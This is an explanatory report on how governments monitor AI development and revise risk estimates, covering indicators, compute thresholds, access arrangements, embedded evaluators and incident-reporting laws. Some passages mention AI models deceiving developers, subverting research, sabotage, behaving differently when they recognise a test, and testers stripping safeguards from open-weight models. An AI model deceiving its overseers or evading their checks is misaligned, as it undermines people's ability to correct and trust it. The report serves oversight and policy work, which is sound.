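# Monitoring AI development and revising estimates of its risks

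## What monitoring AI risk means and why governments began doing it

Monitoring AI risk means repeatedly measuring the same things about artificial intelligence, so that a government can see what has changed and correct its estimate of how likely AI is to cause serious harm and how severe that harm could be. It draws on tests of AI models, records of accidents and misuse, figures on computing power and investment, and expert forecasts. Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes for it in 2023. By 2026 other countries had followed, and an international group of scientists and a United Nations panel were issuing public assessments.

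### Basic terms

Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, program and answer questions about chemistry, while a narrow one might only play chess. Because newer models overtake older ones, a rule or test for "frontier models" covers different systems each year.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Benchmarks are the most standardised kind. Each is a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical score, that lets people compare models. Other evaluations are less standardised. For example, specialists might spend a few days trying to get a model to help them break into a computer network.

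Analysts monitor AI risk by tracking indicators, which are measurable quantities that bear on a risk they cannot observe directly. For example, nobody can observe the chance that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon next year, but analysts can measure how well a model answers questions about laboratory procedure.

Risk here means the probability of an event together with its magnitude, the size of the harm in deaths, money or another stated unit. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way. Both numbers matter. A one-in-ten chance each year of losing £10 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 billion both average £1 million a year, but an organisation that could insure itself against the smaller loss might not survive the larger one. New evidence can also change only one of the two numbers. For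 example, a model that makes hacking cheaper may make attacks more frequent without making the worst attack worse.

"Monitoring" here means any measurement that someone repeats in order to notice change and act on it. In AI safety, engineers also use the word more narrowly for inspecting an AI system while it runs, and companies for tracking their products after release.

### Measuring once and measuring repeatedly

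That usage goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, then at the AI company Anthropic. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as carrying out measurement over time.

Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems and found that their performance varied by gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and again found significant disparities. Each study measured systems at a single point in time, but vendors keep retraining them on new photographs, so a system that passes a test in the spring can fail it by the autumn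 without anyone noticing. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous results instead.

More recently, Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download open-weight models, while companies keep closed models on their own servers. Two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The institute had made the same comparison through most of 2025 and found a gap of six to ten months, so it could also report that the gap had narrowed. The narrowing is likely but not certain, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models.

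A government with several such series can compare trends. For example, Whittlestone and Clark suggested that if AI for attacking computer systems were developing much faster than AI for defending them, a government might put money into defensive AI.

### The case that governments knew too little

Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that governments were finding out about AI too late. Clearview AI and other companies had spread facial recognition quickly and widely, leaving policymakers to deal with the result. Tools for faking video and the recommendation systems of platforms such as YouTube had also caught policymakers unprepared. When officials wanted to know more, they convened experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard. They accepted that an expert panel can be the best way to study a sudden development, but someone has to notice the development first.

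Governments already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. They could measure AI in a similar way, because researchers published most of their papers openly and scored their systems on shared benchmarks. There had also been time to do so, since the technologies troubling legislators had been in research and development for well over a decade. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, even gave a rough idea of how systems not yet built would perform.

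They proposed that governments monitor AI already in use by testing products for bias, robustness and potential for misuse, counting cases of harm, and tracking adoption in each sector. For AI still in development, governments would track research attention, benchmark scores, and inputs such as computing power, data, talent and money. Computer vision, for instance, made up 31.7% of AI papers on the main preprint server in 2020. They suggested that a government watching the field could have looked into facial recognition earlier. They expected inputs to give earlier warning than benchmark scores in some cases, because a developer has to assemble the computing power before it has the model.

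They also said the scheme would most likely fail through a government setting up a measurement body that produced figures no policymaker had asked for. To prevent this, they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a department with a decision to make.

If governments did not act, Whittlestone and Clark predicted "some version" of three developments over the coming years:

- Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that harmed third parties, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
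- The gap in knowledge between companies and governments would widen, policymakers would be unpleasantly surprised, and hurried, imprecise laws would follow.
- Others would fill the gap, most likely measurement schemes that companies paid for and that served commercial interests.

Nobody can score these predictions strictly, because they give no probabilities or dates and depend on governments doing nothing, and several governments acted. Parts of them still look right. Bengio and colleagues list the knowledge gap among the main obstacles to managing AI risk in 2026, and UN News (2026), summarising a United Nations panel's findings, reported that the companies developing the technology carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. The hurried laws are harder to find. Instead, Bengio and colleagues describe major legislation taking years while the best systems improve from month to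 month.

### From public information to privileged access

One limit in the 2021 proposal has not lasted. Whittlestone and Clark wrote in a footnote that governments would study what was commercially available and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. They made a partial exception for national security, where they thought companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats.

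The plan relied on companies continuing to publish. For example, an official would estimate how much computing power a system had needed by reading the paper that described it. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its flagship model, with a technical report that left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

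That case appears in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of how the British government might monitor AI. The institute, a research body in London, adopted the 2021 definitions and added that monitoring should gather measurements in a common format. It found that the government lacked the infrastructure and tools to follow AI developments effectively. Its list of things to measure included inputs, facts about a model and how its developer tested it, outputs such as the number of users, and side effects on people and the environment.

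The institute proposed much more government access to company information than Whittlestone and Clark had. It suggested that companies make standard, mandatory disclosures, for instance on computing power, and share commercially sensitive information, either voluntarily or under statute. It also wanted the government to ask leading developers for notice when they began large training runs. The institute accepted that a company can have good reasons for secrecy, but objected that secrecy left companies to decide what governments would know about the most advanced systems.

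Governments moved in the same direction within months. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes that month. Ten other countries have since set up similar organisations, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The British institute, renamed in 2025, focused on testing frontier models before their release, which requires the privileged access that the 2021 paper had set aside.

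There are good reasons for the change, since a customer cannot test a model that is not yet on sale, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they offer the public. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute wrote that risks now emerge earlier, during development. But the older approach had an advantage, because no company or foreign government can withdraw information that is already public. The British institute has no legal power to compel access, and in autumn 2026 it lost access to new American models for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold them back.

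### The evidence dilemma

Even a well-informed government has difficulty deciding when to act, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which can be hard to remove later. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to harm.

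A government can lose money by waiting for evidence about a risk or by acting before it has that evidence. Suppose a precaution costs £20 million a year and would fully prevent an accident costing £1 billion. The precaution is worth having if the accident's yearly probability is above 2%. Officials do not know whether the probability is 0.5% or 5%, and a study would take two years. If it is 5%, waiting would save £40 million in precautions but add £100 million in expected losses, a net cost of £60 million. If it is 0.5%, acting at once would spend £40 million to avoid £10 million in expected losses, a net cost of £30 million. Monitoring that answered the question in one year instead of two would halve either net cost, but the government would still have to decide whether to take the precaution in the meantime.

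There are real examples of both sides of the dilemma. Some early rules decide which models need extra precautions by how much computing power is used to train them. Developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer, which a training threshold does not count. On the other side, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, without waiting for proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards are easier to defend than a permanent rule because a company can relax them if later tests are reassuring.

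The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released in July 2026, describes the same difficulty: governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but clear evidence may arrive too late to use. The two reports' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel.

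### Regular public reports

The *International AI Safety Report* is an attempt to shorten the delay. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for it, and Britain's science and technology department published an interim version in 2024, titled *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The first full edition followed in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, although the United States withheld its support. The writers summarise evidence and make no policy recommendations.

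An annual report soon proved too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that when the first edition appeared, "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were new and their implications uncertain. By October millions of people were using them daily. The team therefore issued a *First key update* (2025) on capabilities on 15 October and a *Second key update* (2025) on safeguards and risk management on 25 November, before the second edition in February 2026. That edition covers evidence from before December 2025, so a minister who relies on it in December 2026 is using evidence at least a year old. The United Nations plans to supplement its panel's annual reports with shorter briefs for the same reason.

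### The work as a cycle

Monitoring is a cycle of seven steps, whoever does it: choose, obtain, measure, estimate, revise, check and act. A government worried about attacks on hospital computers might choose as its indicator the number of months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It obtains the models by downloading the open ones and asking companies for the rest, then measures them all with the same test. Next it estimates the risk, say a 4% chance within a year of an attack that costs a large hospital £50 million. When the next round of tests shows a smaller gap, officials revise the 4% by an amount they can justify. Later they check their past estimates against what happened. They also act, for instance by paying for better hospital security once the gap falls below a figure they agreed in advance. Better security makes a given level of hacking skill less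 dangerous to hospitals, which changes how the indicator relates to the risk, so the government has to choose again.

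## Choosing what to track

An official who wants to monitor a harm can work backwards from it, asking at each step what has to happen first. To shut down a hospital's computers with the help of AI, criminals have to attempt an attack, and for that they need a capable model, a way to use it, and a way past any safeguards its developer has added. Before that, a company needs chips, money and engineers to build the model. The official can look for something to measure at each stage, from inputs through capabilities, access, safeguards and attempts to the harm itself.

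### From inputs to harm in a cyberattack

For inputs, the official could track the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles statistics on AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total in May at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. The official could also track spending and the number of researchers. For capabilities, the official could use a model's score on a fixed set of hacking tasks, or its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

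Access depends largely on how soon anyone can download a model with a given level of skill. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, hacked about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That roughly matches the AI Security Institute's range of four to seven months, so the estimate is probably right to within a few months. To track safeguards, the official could record how many hours a skilled tester needs to get a closed model to help with an attack it should refuse. This indicator does not cover open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

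Attempts are the hardest link to measure. AI companies can count how many accounts they close for hacking, and researchers can set up decoy servers and count intrusions. But each company sees only its own customers, and victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Harm is easier to count. Epoch AI found in October that US adults were no more likely to face a cyber incident than in June, when Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.

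Computing power was growing quickly while this measure of harm stayed level. Attackers may have been slow to take up the new models, or defenders may have used them too. Figures on individuals could also leave out attacks on hospitals and companies. Better counts of attempted attacks would help to separate these explanations, which is a reason to fund them.

### Early and late indicators

Indicators near the start of the chain give earlier warning but predict harm less well. A company that buys chips, for example, may use them for something harmless. Suppose a worrying change at any link leads to a worrying change at the next one 70% of the time. Inputs are five steps from harm, so a warning based on chip sales would be followed by harm about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). Attempts are one step from harm, so a warning based on them would be followed by harm 70% of the time. An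 official who responded to every warning from chip sales would do so needlessly about five times in six, which is tolerable only if the response has few downsides. Counts of harm raise few false alarms, but they reveal a problem only after people have been hurt.

Access indicators are a useful compromise because they can supply a date. If a closed model first passes a hacking test in December 2026, and the lag stays at six to seven months, criminals will be able to download an equally capable model in June or July 2027. Hospitals could replace some of their weakest systems by then.

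For some risks a late indicator is useless, because nobody can undo the change. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists what governments should track if they want to remain able to restrain AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The list includes:

- stockpiles of AI chips at home and abroad, including smuggled ones
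- how few suppliers make the chips and the equipment for producing them
- AI capabilities, especially progress in automating AI research, and incidents
- AI progress in other countries.

Most of these come early in the chain. Once chips have spread to thousands of buyers, a government cannot easily find them again, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett concludes that no reliable indicator exists before a point of no return, and that governments should therefore act early with measures that impose relatively little burden today. The argument depends on that burden being low, because otherwise the lack of a reliable indicator would justify drastic action in any year, whatever the evidence.

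### What makes a good indicator

An indicator is worth tracking only if some result would change what somebody does. This is why Whittlestone and Clark feared figures that no policymaker had asked for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test with a clearer purpose. Novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers compare their success. Some developers state in advance which capabilities would create an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, so the result can affect whether they release the model.

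The measurement also has to be affordable to repeat. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that trials comparing people with AI are expensive, and that their results are hard to compare over time because the participants' skills differ. A company can survey its staff cheaply every quarter, although their answers are subjective. A rough figure every quarter will often be more useful for noticing change than a careful one every three years.

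Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. People who face a limit on a number have a reason to change the number rather than the thing it stands for (Goodhart's law). In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted to define capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more capable, so that companies could agree to do less of it. They required the definition to work even if companies relabelled their projects to escape it, and to be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research.

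Pretraining loss meets some of these criteria and fails others. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Loss condenses broad ability into one number, and a developer can measure it before the riskier later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

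The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 set out Kaplan's reasons in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer can raise a model's loss at almost no cost, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining. To report a lower score on a general test of ability, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, where o3 scored 149. A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

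Anthropic was criticising a rival's proposal, but outside researchers shared part of its concern. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported a limit on loss as one measure among several, while warning that developers could game it. A model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, but they remarked that it could surely still be extremely capable.

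### Measuring how far AI research is automated

Companies increasingly use AI to develop AI, which could speed up progress and leave people less able to check the work. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking this trend. Some measure how much research AI does or how fast the field moves. Others measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets.

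| Metric | Who would report it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks, such as replicating a paper | Companies and outside testers | The vague goals and long projects of real research |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Companies and research groups | Trends, because participants differ between trials |
| Share of staged sabotage that a company's checks catch | Companies | Whether a model would attempt sabotage unprompted |
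| Tests for deception, cheating and similar behaviour | Companies and outside testers | Misconduct by models that recognise a test |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Companies or outside researchers | The cause of the fall, and any rise in the best score |
| Staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work | Companies, using outside survey designs | Tasks that staff no longer think of as their own |
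| Surveys on AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, in confidence to governments | Whether the decisions were good |
| Researchers' use of time, logged by software | Companies, using outside software | Mental effort and thinking away from the screen |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of review | Companies | Defects that nobody finds |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies, in confidence to governments | Attempts that escape detection |
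| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies, or outsiders using public data | Automation that makes the remaining staff more valuable |
| Division of computing power between uses | Companies, in confidence to governments; outside estimates | Whether automation or customer demand caused a shift |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies, in confidence to governments | Whether automation or chip prices caused a rise |
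| List of actions AI may take without human approval | Companies | Staff who ignore the rules or approve without looking |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in major decisions is more worrying if defects in AI-produced work are also rising. The spending metric can mislead when read alone. Suppose a company spends £600 million on computing for research and £400 million on staff and everything else, so computing is 60% of the budget. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 69% without any further automation.

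Most of the metrics measure automation only after it has happened. They can also barely change while progress speeds up sharply. For example, a project might have 90 days of work that AI can do and 10 days of direction that only people can give. If AI cuts the 90 days to one, the project takes 11 days. Automating the last tenth with the same speed-up would cut the total to just over one day, so a small rise in the automated share would make the project about ten times faster.

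Companies would collect most of these figures themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Some already publish related numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI does, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. Outside checks have begun, but the evaluator METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

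Output that is easy to count needs particular care as a measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. But AI makes it easy to write code of little value. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

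### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). A model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use the 10^26 threshold, as 机器之心 notes.

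Compute appealed to lawmakers for practical reasons. Scaling laws linked it to performance, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 was above outside estimates for every existing model, so it would apply to the next generation. The EU law treats compute as only one approximation of capability and allows the European Commission to change its threshold.

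Developers also expected their models to keep growing. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-5 did not continue the growth of earlier GPT models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that doing so would have required about 10^27 operations for pretraining.

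In December 2026, Kaplan revealed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A rule that relies only on a 10^26-operation threshold can therefore miss frontier models. Kaplan also thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever crossing that threshold.

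Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so its largest could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Other companies' models may also be above that threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

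Compute thresholds weaken because developers learn to do more with the same compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A requirement of 10^26 operations would fall to 10^25 in about 25 months at the slow end of that range, and in less than seven months at the fast end.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for a 10^25 threshold, which by the same arithmetic would have the same problem in seven months to two years. David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objected that it would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He also said that 10^25 was about a hundred times below leading models. The difference turned out to be less than tenfold for most of the 2026 Claude models, which weakens his comparison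 but doesn't address his objection about smaller developers' costs.

### The remaining case for compute thresholds

A government can still use compute to decide which models to examine, provided it then tests them to judge the danger. The threshold can be low, because a model that crosses it is tested rather than banned. The government would have to lower the threshold regularly and add another way to select capable models for testing when they fall below it.

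Efficiency gains also help some developers more than others. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Somebody with a small, hidden cluster would therefore gain less than the frontier companies. Nesov made a related point with guessed figures. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and efficiency has since tripled, copying it would still take 10^26 operations. That requirement offers protection only if the dangerous capabilities first appear in models of that size.

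Another option is to track all the computing power a company uses for research, instead of its largest training run. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for producing training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With these assumed exponents, doubling research compute while labour stays the same speeds up progress by about 37%.

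Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload by purpose and chip-hours, let auditors check the logs, and publish the totals. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. The auditors would need access to information inside the companies, whereas an outsider can estimate chip sales without permission.

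## Legal powers, access and reporting duties

A government can see only as much of an AI company's work as the law, an agreement or the company's goodwill allows. To learn how often the company's models try to get around the company's own checks, the government needs someone inside the company to show it the records.

### Five levels of access

The shallowest level of access is to public information, which includes research papers, the documentation that companies publish with their models, prices, job advertisements and chip sales. Officials can collect this information freely, and outsiders can check the officials' conclusions. It leaves out whatever companies choose not to disclose, such as the size of GPT-4.

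Officials also test models after release, when the public can already buy them or download them for free. NIST assessed the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026. Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and retrain it, as a determined criminal might. With a closed model, they can test only the version the company offers. If it refuses a request, they may not know whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards worked, and the company can change the model between rounds of tests.

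Testing before release gives a company time to fix what the testers find. Developers frequently give the US government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), so the testers can measure a model's capabilities separately from its tendency to refuse. But the testers examine one version for a limited time. The developer may keep training the model afterwards, and its staff may already have been using it for months.

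To monitor that internal use, a government needs access to internal models and company records. The records include logs of what AI agents did, safety test results, incident reports and how computing power is divided between projects. They can show a trend between releases, but they leave out anything nobody wrote down. Officials also will not ask for records they don't know exist.

People placed inside a company can learn what information to request. They can talk to engineers, follow up surprising answers and notice when staff ignore a written rule. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, cites the example of the Pentagon, which stations inspectors in its contractors' factories to monitor weapons production. However, the public learns little of what such people see, because they work under confidentiality rules and those who depend on a company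 for access may hesitate to criticise it.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two companies gave this deepest level of access to outsiders, though not to governments. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of the evaluator METR had nearly the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

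OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A company's right to redact a report can matter nearly as much as a veto if the confidential evidence is also the most informative, as METR found in its October assessment of Anthropic. Readers can still judge a redacted report if the evaluator tells them roughly how much the company removed and whether the missing evidence supports the published conclusion. Delays are harder to allow for, because if a report on a model comes out four months late, the company may already have replaced the model.

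METR has access comparable to a bank examiner's, but it can only publish its findings. A bank examiner works for a regulator, which can order a bank to change its practices.

### Federal testing in the United States

The main civilian testing body in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since taken its current name because the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".

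The centre works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The tests focus on hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

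President Trump added a second channel on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
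3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of important infrastructure can strengthen their defences before the public gets the model.

The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. It also defines covered models by their hacking ability alone, so a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISSI could still test such a model under a separate agreement.

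The scheme's workings are largely secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration met its 1 August deadline for designing the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose institute temporarily lost access to new American models that autumn.

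### The White House accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, did not sign the accord.

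The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has undertaken to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
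| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum in-house standards for these controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. None of the five undertakings requires the auditor's findings to be sent to the government or the public. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord could become more useful for monitoring if it led to legislation, which the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

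### Britain, the European Union, China and the United Nations

Britain's AI Security Institute still relies on developers' cooperation, and some members of Parliament want more legislation. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker called for the country's AI principles to be put into law and for businesses to appoint officers responsible for AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Putting the principles into law would not by itself give the institute the power to test an unreleased model. Parliament would have to create that power separately and decide who could use it and when.

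The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the rules apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratories.

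Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public generative AI that can influence public opinion. Officials therefore learn about many products before or around their launch, although the rules grew largely out of concern about content. China's cybersecurity rules have also required operators of critical infrastructure to report more serious incidents within one hour since November 2025. These rules may not cover a model that deceived its developer without disrupting a network. For frontier risks, companies have signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

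The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research. The panel has no inspection powers, so its reports depend on what companies, governments and academics have already disclosed.

### A comparison of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, also compared how well prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. It used public information up to 31 August 2026 to grade each country on 22 indicators. The two highest grades meant that a country had "relatively stable arrangements".

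About two-thirds of the countries had such arrangements for spotting signs of risk and monitoring them continuously. More than 40% had them for independent verification, and around 40% for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards. Only about a quarter, or some six countries, had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Many governments therefore have a body that monitors risks but no dependable way for companies to report incidents to it.

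The paper warns against reading its results as a ranking. Thirteen of the countries are rich and only three are in the two lowest income groups, so the sample does not represent the world. Grading from public documents also favours countries that publish a lot. For example, a secret American testing framework would earn no credit however well it worked, and a published British policy might earn some even if nobody followed it.

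### What companies have to report

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange between developers, researchers and governments, meant to help them all learn. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of an event that meets a definition. The definition and the reporting deadline therefore largely determine what the authority sees.

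The rules that matter most for frontier companies are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as amended in 2026, and the EU's AI Act. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details of the EU law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
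| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

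In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including any role outside evaluators played. Normally every three months, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which informs the state about systems the public cannot test.

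SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers have to report harm from such a risk, as well as injuries or deaths that result from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model. They also have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline shortens to 24 hours.

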